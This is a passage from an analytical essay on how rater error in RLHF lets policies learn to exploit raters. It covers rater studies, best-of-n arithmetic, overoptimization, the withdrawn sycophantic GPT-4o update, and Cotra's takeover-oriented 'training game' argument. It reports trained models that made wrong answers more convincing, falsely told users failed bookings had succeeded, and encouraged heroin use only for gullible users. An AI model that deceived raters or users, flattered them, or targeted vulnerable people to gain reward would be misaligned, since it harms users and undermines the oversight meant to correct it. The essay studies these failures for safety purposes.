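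More specific questions may make ratings more consistent. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared evaluations of repeated medical consultations and found that case-specific criteria ranked doctors and AI systems more consistently than several of the broad ratings did, although it covered only ten scenarios.

### When raters don't have time to check

Raters can miss flaws in a long response or program that they would recognise if they found them. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), students wrote tests to look for 38 known defects in a piece of software. Among those working without AI, seven found none and the best three found only nine each. The typical student may have done worse than those in the data, because participants could withhold their results.

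A preference rater only has to find enough defects to tell which of two programs is worse. Suppose the programs are identical except that one has an extra defect, which the rater has a one-in-four chance of noticing. A rater who guesses after missing the defect will choose the worse program 37.5% of the time. But if the worse program also has neater comments, and the rater goes by those after missing the defect, they will choose it 75% of the time. The rater misses the defect equally often in both cases, but only in the second could a policy learn to exploit this by writing neater comments.

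Programmers may be inclined to trust AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review of such code and rated it more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. It also cites a test in which 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security checks.

Reading a model's reasoning is also slow. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), annotators read models' step-by-step reasoning and predicted whether the final response would be safe. One annotator estimated that studying 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours. Annotators who trained on such examples were less accurate than those who didn't, so extra preparation doesn't always help.

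More time seems to help, up to a point. In Google DeepMind's first round of fact-checking, raters judged about 25 sentences an hour. In a later round, raters from the same pool judged about 13 an hour, and the accuracy of those working unaided rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The raters also had more practice by then, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the slower pace.

Recchia and colleagues ran a second study with specialist questions in the same fields as the first. Ten people who spent about 20 minutes researching each question online were right 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the earlier participants, who had no sources. Individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. In another part of the study, participants saw an AI's answer before starting their research. One wave could take longer than 20 minutes and earned $15 for each correct answer, but few used the extra time, and accuracy in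 the main comparison group stayed at 74%. These studies are too small and too different to show how much each additional minute of research improves accuracy.

### When raters can't see the consequences

Knowledge and time don't help a rater whose judgement depends on something that hasn't happened yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares how people rate a chatbot straight after talking to it with how they rate it once they know the outcome.

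The main setting is an online shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and has three products to choose from. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. An unsuitable purchase scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0.

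Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating depends on the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot can influence. In simplified form:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s \mid m)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{later}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible fact, such as the television having or lacking 8K, and $U(s)$ is what the purchase would be worth in that case. The customer's belief $b(s \mid m)$ depends on the chatbot's message $m$, but the actual probability $P(s)$ does not. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K, but the chatbot claims the cheapest one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. The customer expects the purchase to be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, though its actual value is −1. An honest answer would lead the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The customer would therefore prefer the false claim if they compared the answers immediately,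 but the honest answer if they waited until the television was delivered.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. For both, a larger language model played the customer and the judge, and supplied 10,000 training examples. One version was trained on preferences the judge formed straight after the conversation, and the other on preferences it formed after learning whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, half using each version.

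| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same rating immediately after the conversation, although one had left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with the value of the customer's decision. If the ratings were normally distributed, the reported averages and spreads would imply that a customer of the better chatbot was happier than a customer of the worse one roughly 49% of the time immediately after the conversation, and roughly 71% of the time after learning the outcome.

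These errors are highly predictable from the information available to the chatbot, which shows that the television lacks 8K resolution and that the customer can't check, so a false claim will win approval. But customers in the experiment had to rely on the chatbot unusually heavily, whereas real shoppers can often read the specifications themselves. An AI also supplied the training preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure how often human raters would have rewarded false claims during training. It does show that people didn't notice the difference between the finished chatbots until they learned the outcome.

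Experts can also misjudge outcomes. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts, spending about 100 hours on each. Before the work started, expert reviewers scored the AI's ideas higher for expected effectiveness, at 6.00 out of 10 against 4.83 for the human ones. After seeing the experiments, reviewers gave the AI's ideas 4.13 and the human ones 4.78.

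The study included so few projects that the final difference could be chance, so it doesn't show that the AI's ideas were worse. But their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, which means reviewers had overestimated them more. If some recognisable quality made the AI's ideas look promising, a policy could learn to produce that quality without learning to produce ideas that work.

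People who rate robots and other agents also have to predict how well the agent will perform, for example when comparing a quick route beside a cliff with a slower one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports an experiment in which priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their labels. It also proves that, under idealised conditions, if a rater misestimates the value of an action by $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is ten times the original misjudgement.

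### Why the rate need not rise steadily

The table lists the error rates found by comparing raters with a separate reference judgement. The raters judged sentences or chose answers, so these rates are only a guide to error rates on RLHF preference pairs.

| Judgement | Who judged | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences an AI was confident about | Majority of crowdworkers | 18% |
| Sentences an AI was unsure about | Majority of crowdworkers | 29% |
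| Specialist questions, about 20 minutes of research | Ten individuals | 27% |
| Specialist questions, own knowledge only | Individual crowdworkers | 45% |

Raters prefer the worse response more often when they know less about the subject. The error rate is unknown for work that takes a professional several hours. GDPval reports only an agreement rate for such work, and that rate has stayed roughly flat.

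When raters choose between two options and cannot tell which is better, their error rate should level off at 50%. It can go higher only if something steers them towards the wrong answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, for example, participants answered questions alone and then discussed each one with an AI model that they knew was usually right. Each person got four questions, one of which the model had previously answered wrongly. Participants gave the correct answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, an error rate of about 63%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies an error rate of about 18% on the other questions. The 72 correct answers also overstate how often participants overruled the model, because in 20 of those conversations the model had switched to the right answer itself.

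A calculation can separate errors due to guessing from errors due to being misled. Suppose raters know the better response in a share $k$ of pairs, guess in a share $g$, and are all misled into choosing the worse response in the remaining share $m$. The divergence rate is $m + g/2$, and the predictable part is $m$. Two raters disagree only on half of the pairs where they guess, so their agreement rate is $1 - g/2$. The table applies this to three invented sets of pairs.

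| Pairs | Know | Guess | Misled | Divergence rate | Agreement | Predictable divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Obscure | 20% | 80% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Deceptive | 65% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 95% | 25% |

The obscure pairs have the highest divergence rate, but a policy can't exploit those errors. The deceptive pairs have fewer wrong labels, but most of them are predictable, and raters agree as often as they do on the easy pairs. By the same calculation, GDPval's 70.8% agreement would mean that experts guessed on about 58% of comparisons. It wouldn't show how often something misled them on the other 42%.

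Real raters may not guess at random when a task is too hard for them. They can still see which response is longer or more confident, and earlier experiments found that both can influence their judgement. If raters choose the more confident response 60% of the time when they can't assess the content, most labels will favour that response even where it is worse. A policy can learn this bias even though it is slight and the labels look like guesses.

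### Whether AI help keeps raters accurate

Developers hope to prevent these errors by giving raters AI help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a well-designed assistant should let a person and an AI judge better together than either could alone. It also warns that people may defer to an AI that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

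Jain and colleagues tested both possibilities by varying how much of their AI fact-checker's work raters saw. Some groups saw only its search results and selected quotations, while others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences that were hardest for the AI, where unaided people were more accurate than it was.

Raters who saw the search results and quotations did better than unaided raters. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gain and loss roughly cancelled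 out, so this group did not improve significantly overall.

Accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3% when the AI judged only the sentences it was confident about and unaided people decided the rest by majority vote. It rose to 91.3% when those people were also given the AI's quotations.

The benefit from showing quotations disappeared once the raters had more practice. Practised raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were significantly less accurate than those working alone. A developer would therefore have to keep testing an assistant as both the raters and the AI change.

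In their second study, Recchia and colleagues found that after researching each question for about 20 minutes, freelancers became more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Before the research, the 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 specialist questions and knew that it was right most of the time. Finding support for one of its claims may have made them trust its conclusion.

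Half of the people who saw GPT-4's answers also received its suggestions for what to check, but the suggestions didn't help. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them, 75% for GPT-4 itself and 73% for the ten people who never saw its answers. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

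Although GPT-4's answers didn't raise accuracy, they probably changed which mistakes people made. People who start from the same wrong answer are more likely to make the same mistake, which a majority vote can't correct.

How much this helps a rater-modelling policy depends on whether the policy shares the assistant's errors. If both have learned the same falsehood, the policy's attempt at a good answer already wins approval, so predicting the rater adds nothing. But a policy that can detect the assistant's error can also predict that the rater will accept it, and so can earn more reward by repeating it. An assistant weaker than the policy is therefore a particular risk.

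Debate, in which an AI argues for each side, has had mixed results with human judges. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants who read arguments for both answers before talking to the model did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Overall, they were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for those who did not read the arguments, but the planned test found no significant overall benefit. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters two opposing fact-checks neither helped nor harmed them, possibly because the raters ignored both.

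The advantage that human-AI teams showed in earlier work may not last as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI beat both the AI and people working alone. They suggest that participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the AI's answer on the others. That advantage shrinks once the AI knows nearly everything the person does. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better alone and hurt when the AI was.

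Help works better when raters can test what the AI gives them. In the software experiment, students with AI support found significantly more defects than those without. All but one of the 30 supported students found at least one defect, and together they found 33 of the 38. The AI could help them write tests, and a failing test gives a student something concrete to investigate. Similarly, a rater can read a quotation from a website and decide whether it supports the claim.

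AI reviewers may still miss errors that depend on specialist knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that broke the conventions of particular fields, such as counting days the wrong way when calculating an insurance premium. Across five short functions, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the bug relied on knowledge that wasn't in the code. A human rater who also didn't know the convention would have no reason to suspect a problem.

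Raters' accuracy also depends on their attitudes towards AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI's entries in tables of emissions data. Those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool making diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use it. People who had seen one error in ten offered 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five offered 21. It made no significant difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. This suggests that people may not treat an error on an easy task as a stronger warning than one on a hard task, though the experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not accuracy in judging its work.

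### When tests replace raters

Developers can avoid rater error on some hard tasks by rewarding results that a machine can check, but many realistic tasks are only partly checkable. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on 100 cases in simulated medical records, using 670 checkpoints. Software can confirm that the agent made the right changes to a record, but judging its reasoning and written notes requires a list of criteria. An agent succeeds only if it passes both kinds of check.

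If tests replace raters on tasks with checkable answers, the rate at which raters prefer the worse response could rise or fall on the remaining tasks. Raters would no longer judge difficult mathematics and programming, where they might make many mistakes, or simple questions with clear answers. They would still judge casual conversation, where many disagreements are matters of taste, as well as personal advice and research plans, whose results may take months to appear.

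Another AI can judge some of these tasks, but that is not the same as checking an answer. OpenAI trained a grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It agreed with experts less often on work from OpenAI's strongest models, possibly because models tend to favour their own responses. Moving the checkable tasks to automatic tests also makes the remaining human labels harder to audit, because comparing raters' labels with those tests was the easiest way to find their mistakes.

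## How training against raters raises the rate

In the first section's invented dataset, the divergence rate rose during training even though the raters' habits stayed the same. It rose because training selects for high-scoring responses, and some of these score well only because raters overrate them.

### Picking the best of 16

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

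Suppose raters overrate 2% of a policy's responses, and the reward model has learned to do the same. Suppose also that an overrated response always outscores the others, and that every response has the same independent 2% chance of being overrated. The chance that at least one of 16 candidates is overrated is

$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 0.28$$

so 28% of the responses the developer keeps are overrated, up from 2%. With 64 candidates the share is 73%.

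Both assumptions make the increase larger. An overrated response may not always win. If scores follow a bell curve and overrated responses get a bonus of one standard deviation, about 8% of selected responses are overrated. A bonus of two standard deviations raises that to 17%. Overrated responses may also cluster on certain prompts. If raters overrate 20% of the responses to 10% of prompts, and none of the rest, the average is still 2%. Best-of-16 picks an overrated response for 97% of the affected prompts, but for only 9.7% of all prompts.

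Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, but the arithmetic is similar. With the penalty described in the first section, the best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one response has a 2% probability and scores $\Delta$ higher than all the others, which score the same. Its new probability exceeds one half when $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is greater than 49, which means $\Delta$ is more than about $3.9\beta$.

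*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two are common, and the better of them gets the higher reward. The third has a 2% probability, the lowest quality and the highest reward. Someone who audited a few ordinary responses would probably see only the common ones and conclude that the reward tracked quality.

Selection can also make errors rarer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that best-of-n sampling changes the share of bad responses by

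$$n \operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\, U^{\,n-1}\right)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the response is bad and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than it does. The covariance is positive when bad responses rank higher on average than the others, and negative when they rank lower.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophancy, using factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Sampling more candidates made the selected response more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Sycophancy could therefore become almost certain on a minority of prompts even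 while the overall average fell.

Under the theory, a model that already behaves well also gets worse slowly at first. Early in training, the change in the share of bad responses is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share at the start. With the same difference in average reward, the share changes about 13 times more slowly for a model that gives bad responses 2% of the time than for one that gives them half the time. The growth speeds up as bad responses become more common.

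### Errors of the reward model and errors of the rater

A response can get too much reward for two reasons. The reward model may have mispredicted the raters, who would reject the response if they saw it, or the raters may approve of it by mistake. Much of the research on overoptimization, where the reward keeps rising while real quality falls, concerns only the reward model's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. When the researchers optimized a policy against a smaller model, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the curve

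$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the responses from the original policy's. The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. The gold model could not be wrong by definition, so the whole decline came from the smaller model's failure to copy it.

More labels reduce this kind of error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

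$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Doubling the divergence that the data can support therefore means squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The same law held when they added random noise to the labels.

Collecting more labels doesn't average out raters' systematic errors. If most raters prefer answers with links they haven't opened, the reward model will learn that preference more accurately from a million labels than from a thousand. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time. The new labels can correct the model's scores for responses that only it overrates, but they will confirm its high scores for responses that raters overrate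 too.

For either kind of error, where it falls in the ranking matters more than the average rate. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by comparing reward models that rank different parts of the quality range backwards. Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the best 10% of responses and ranks everything else correctly. It is wrong on only 1% of random pairs, because it errs only when both responses are in the top 10%. A second model ranks the best 10% correctly, above everything else, but reverses the order of the other 90%. It is wrong on 81% of random pairs.

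With best-of-64 sampling, at least one candidate almost always comes from the top tenth, so the second model selects a response at about the 98th percentile of quality on average, while the first selects one at about the 92nd. Ranking these two reward models by their error rates on random pairs would wrongly put the first one ahead.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking how true quality varies with rank among a policy's candidates, and using the result to decide when to stop adding candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a flawed reward doesn't always cause a decline in true quality. For example, adding the same constant to every score makes all the scores wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged.

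### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Gao and colleagues had no people in their experiment who could be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to notice. They used two tasks with known answers:

- QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. The policy picked one of two answers and argued for it.
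- APPS, a set of programming problems where a correct program must pass every test, 34 on average.

They trained two policies to answer QuALITY questions, one using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other using a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they had too few human labels to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so this reward approximated the checking a hurried rater would do.

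The evaluators on QuALITY were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Wen and colleagues had dismissed careless and inaccurate evaluators beforehand, and paid the rest more for correct judgements. None of the evaluators knew whether a response came from the policy before or after training.

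| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be due to the policy failing different questions after training.

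The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained policy's outputs. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained policy's arguments were less often self-contradictory, and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. One incorrect program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The policy had never seen the evaluator's tests, but it had apparently learned to handle the kind of simple cases people check.

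Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true answers. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong responses that people accepted rose much less, so the flaws in the reward seem to have caused most of the effect. The figures show that the accuracy of similar people changed as the policy changed, but they are not divergence rates, because these evaluators judged single responses instead of choosing between two.

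In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems they had found in the code. During training on QuALITY, the reward models received the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could not tell whether the argument was true. The policy received only the start of the passage, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as not containing enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their policies chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

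They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

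Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the criticism. They argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human raters, who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable, since their own evaluators couldn't read the whole passage in three minutes. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy, which could then gain reward mainly by sounding right.

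Nobody has repeated the human part of the study, and Chandna and colleagues retrained only the policy rewarded by the Arena-based model. The programming result has fewer known problems, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged cramped, unreadable code. The experiments are good evidence that a policy can learn to make its errors harder to notice, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the policy could have learned the right answer.

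### When a few users reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already found a similar effect in a different setting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations from the current model and trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones.

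The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the policy tried to book tickets or restaurants with a tool that always failed, but users could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the policy learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted approval for harmful choices. The trained policy told a chef who had once overdosed on heroin that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea.

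Not every real user would reward advice like that, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting do so. The policy had access to a short note on each user's history and character, describing some as gullible and others as independent. It learned to give the harmful advice to the gullible users and behaved normally with the rest. Its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

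In this experiment, a low average rate did not protect the 2%. A policy that encouraged every user would have lost approval from the other 98%, but a policy that could tell the groups apart and encouraged only the 2% gained their approval without losing any from the rest.

A less reliable clue would have changed the result. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from a gullible user as it loses from anyone else. Giving that reply to users who show the clue then increases average reward only if more than half of them are gullible. If 2% of all users are gullible, and the clue appears in 90% of them but also in 5% of other users, only 27% of the users who show it are gullible, so the harmful reply loses reward on average. When gullible users are rare, the policy needs a very accurate clue to gain reward by targeting them. Williams and colleagues tested subtler clues with half the users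 gullible, and in some cases the policy had slightly more trouble telling gullible users from the others.

The usual remedies did not work well. Harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy setting even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the policy from lying, but the policy began to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

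We can't infer from simulated users how often real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues also note that paid raters are harder to target, because a policy usually has no information about the individual who will judge its response. But it does receive the prompt, so it can exploit any mistake most raters make on a particular kind of question.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

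OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable responses. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

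The checks before release failed partly because they, like the training, relied on users' approval. OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, measuring their ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well. If training teaches a model to exploit a mistake that users make, a test based on similar users' opinions will tend to show an improvement.

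This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it doesn't give a rate. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also didn't say how often users had given a thumbs-up to a response that wrongly flattered them.

### AI judges that follow written criteria

Developers who use an AI to judge responses can introduce the same kind of bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in the Meta study of sycophancy that supplied the figures on unwarranted agreement. They searched a list of 3,602 values for 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus then wrote two sets of grading criteria for each value, one emphasizing the value and the other its opposite.

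The request to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria nearly required it. The social harmony criteria rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". An AI judge that follows this instruction perfectly will still predictably prefer the worse response.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with each of the 40 sets of criteria. After 1,000 steps, the policies whose criteria emphasized the value agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test prompts, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts, a difference of 2.95 points. A policy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so the emphasized criteria added only about two points to what neutral criteria produced. The difference between the paired policies was nevertheless in the same direction for all 20 values, and it grew throughout training:

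| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement with emphasized criteria |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The difference was still growing when training stopped, so it might have exceeded 2.95 points with more training. But that figure isn't typical, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values to produce the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, emphasizing the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A developer can read an AI judge's criteria before training and remove a line that rewards agreement with a false claim, which is harder to do with a human rater's habits.

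## Does a low divergence rate leave little pressure to model the rater?

The hope that training will leave a goodness heuristic alone, because predicting raters' mistakes would earn so little extra reward, depends on four claims:

1. The policy learns a goodness heuristic early, before it can predict its raters well.
2. The heuristic already earns nearly all the available reward.
3. Raters rarely prefer a worse response in a way that a policy could predict.
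4. Training changes a policy only as far as the change earns more reward.

If all four are true, rater-modelling should gain ground slowly or not at all.

### An exchange in 2022

A version of this argument came up in the comments under Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer. Magma rewards Alex using human judgements and automatic measures, such as whether it won a game. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training, and it knows a lot about the people who judge it.

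Cotra argues that this training would push Alex to "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to its judges and knowingly going against their intentions wherever that earned more reward. In one example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex loses reward if it reports that the Earth goes round the Sun. In another, Alex makes a supply chain more efficient day-to-day but more likely to fail in a rare shortage, a risk its judges underestimate. Cotra doesn't think more thoughtful judges would solve the problem, because Alex would learn to exploit their blind spots instead.

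A reader called Not Relevant objected in the comments, many of which appear in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*. Not Relevant thought that working out what pleases human judges isn't very complicated, so a model would learn good ways of doing it early, and these should keep working after the model understands its situation. In Not Relevant's view, the remaining pressure to value reward for its own sake "seems very weak", because reward and what people want would conflict only because of operator error, cosmic rays and other very rare events. A developer could increase the pressure by announcing an "opposite day" and reversing the sign of the reward, but nobody would do that on purpose.

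Cotra disagreed about how often conflicts arise, replying that in nearly every complex training episode, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright. For example, it could play down small flaws in its work or tell its judges what they want to hear.

Not Relevant found this "pretty convincing" but asked whether a model would learn each such trick directly or work it out by reasoning about reward, and whether, once such reasoning appeared, training would convert the model's whole objective to it or add it to the existing heuristics. Not Relevant mentioned conflicting evidence. Some research suggests that a network with good accuracy may not move to a better rule, even a simpler one. Research on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has fitted its training data, suggests that it sometimes does.

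The earlier sections support Cotra's view of frequency more than Not Relevant's. Raters who miss confident falsehoods or reward unwarranted agreement are far more common than cosmic rays. But those sections don't show that nearly every complex task offers a reward for being less than forthright.

### How much reward is at stake

The reward gap depends on more than the divergence rate. In its simplest form it is

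$$G = d\,b - c$$

where $d$ is the share of training prompts on which raters predictably favour a worse response, $b$ is the average extra reward for giving that response, and $c$ is the average cost of modelling the rater, spread over all prompts. If raters favour a worse response on 2% of prompts, and giving it earns one extra point each time, the gap before costs is 0.02.

A policy that gains only 0.02 points at a time, but on 90% of prompts, has almost the same gap, 0.018. Conflicts could therefore be as common as Cotra thinks and still produce a gap as small as the one from rare conflicts.

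In the first section's invented dataset, the gap is larger. The fitted reward favours the worse response on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, by $\ln(80/20)$ or 1.39, so $G$ is 0.139 before costs. (The policy gains on all 100 pairs, so $d$ is 10% here, not the 8% predictable divergence rate.)

The reward $c$ that a policy loses by modelling its raters matters most when divergence is rare. The policy will sometimes wrongly predict that a rater prefers the worse response, and lose reward by giving it. Its extra reasoning may also lose reward if the developer penalises long responses. Suppose these losses average 0.01 points per prompt and each successful exploitation gains half a point. Rater-modelling then increases reward only if $d$ is above 2%. Below that, more training makes rater-modelling rarer, so a low divergence rate would protect the goodness heuristic.

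A policy could avoid most of this penalty by modelling the rater only on prompts where divergence seems likely. If it did so on 5% of prompts, and those included all the divergent ones, the average penalty would fall to 0.0005 points and the break-even rate to 0.1%.

Cotra argues that honesty can match the training game only if Alex never meets a training situation where it could realise that dishonesty would earn more reward. Even "a few such situations" would make the training game the better strategy. With no penalty, this follows from the formula, since $G$ is positive whenever $d$ and $b$ are. But this shows only which strategy earns the most reward, and training could stop before reaching it.

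Cotra recognises this in the post's *Appendices*. If honesty received "almost as much reward" as playing the training game, Cotra thinks it possible, though far from certain, that training would produce an honest model because honesty is simpler or more natural. But Cotra expects a larger gap in reward, because people have large blind spots. The disagreement with Not Relevant is therefore mostly about the size of $G$, which the divergence rate alone doesn't determine.

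### When the policy has no good response to give

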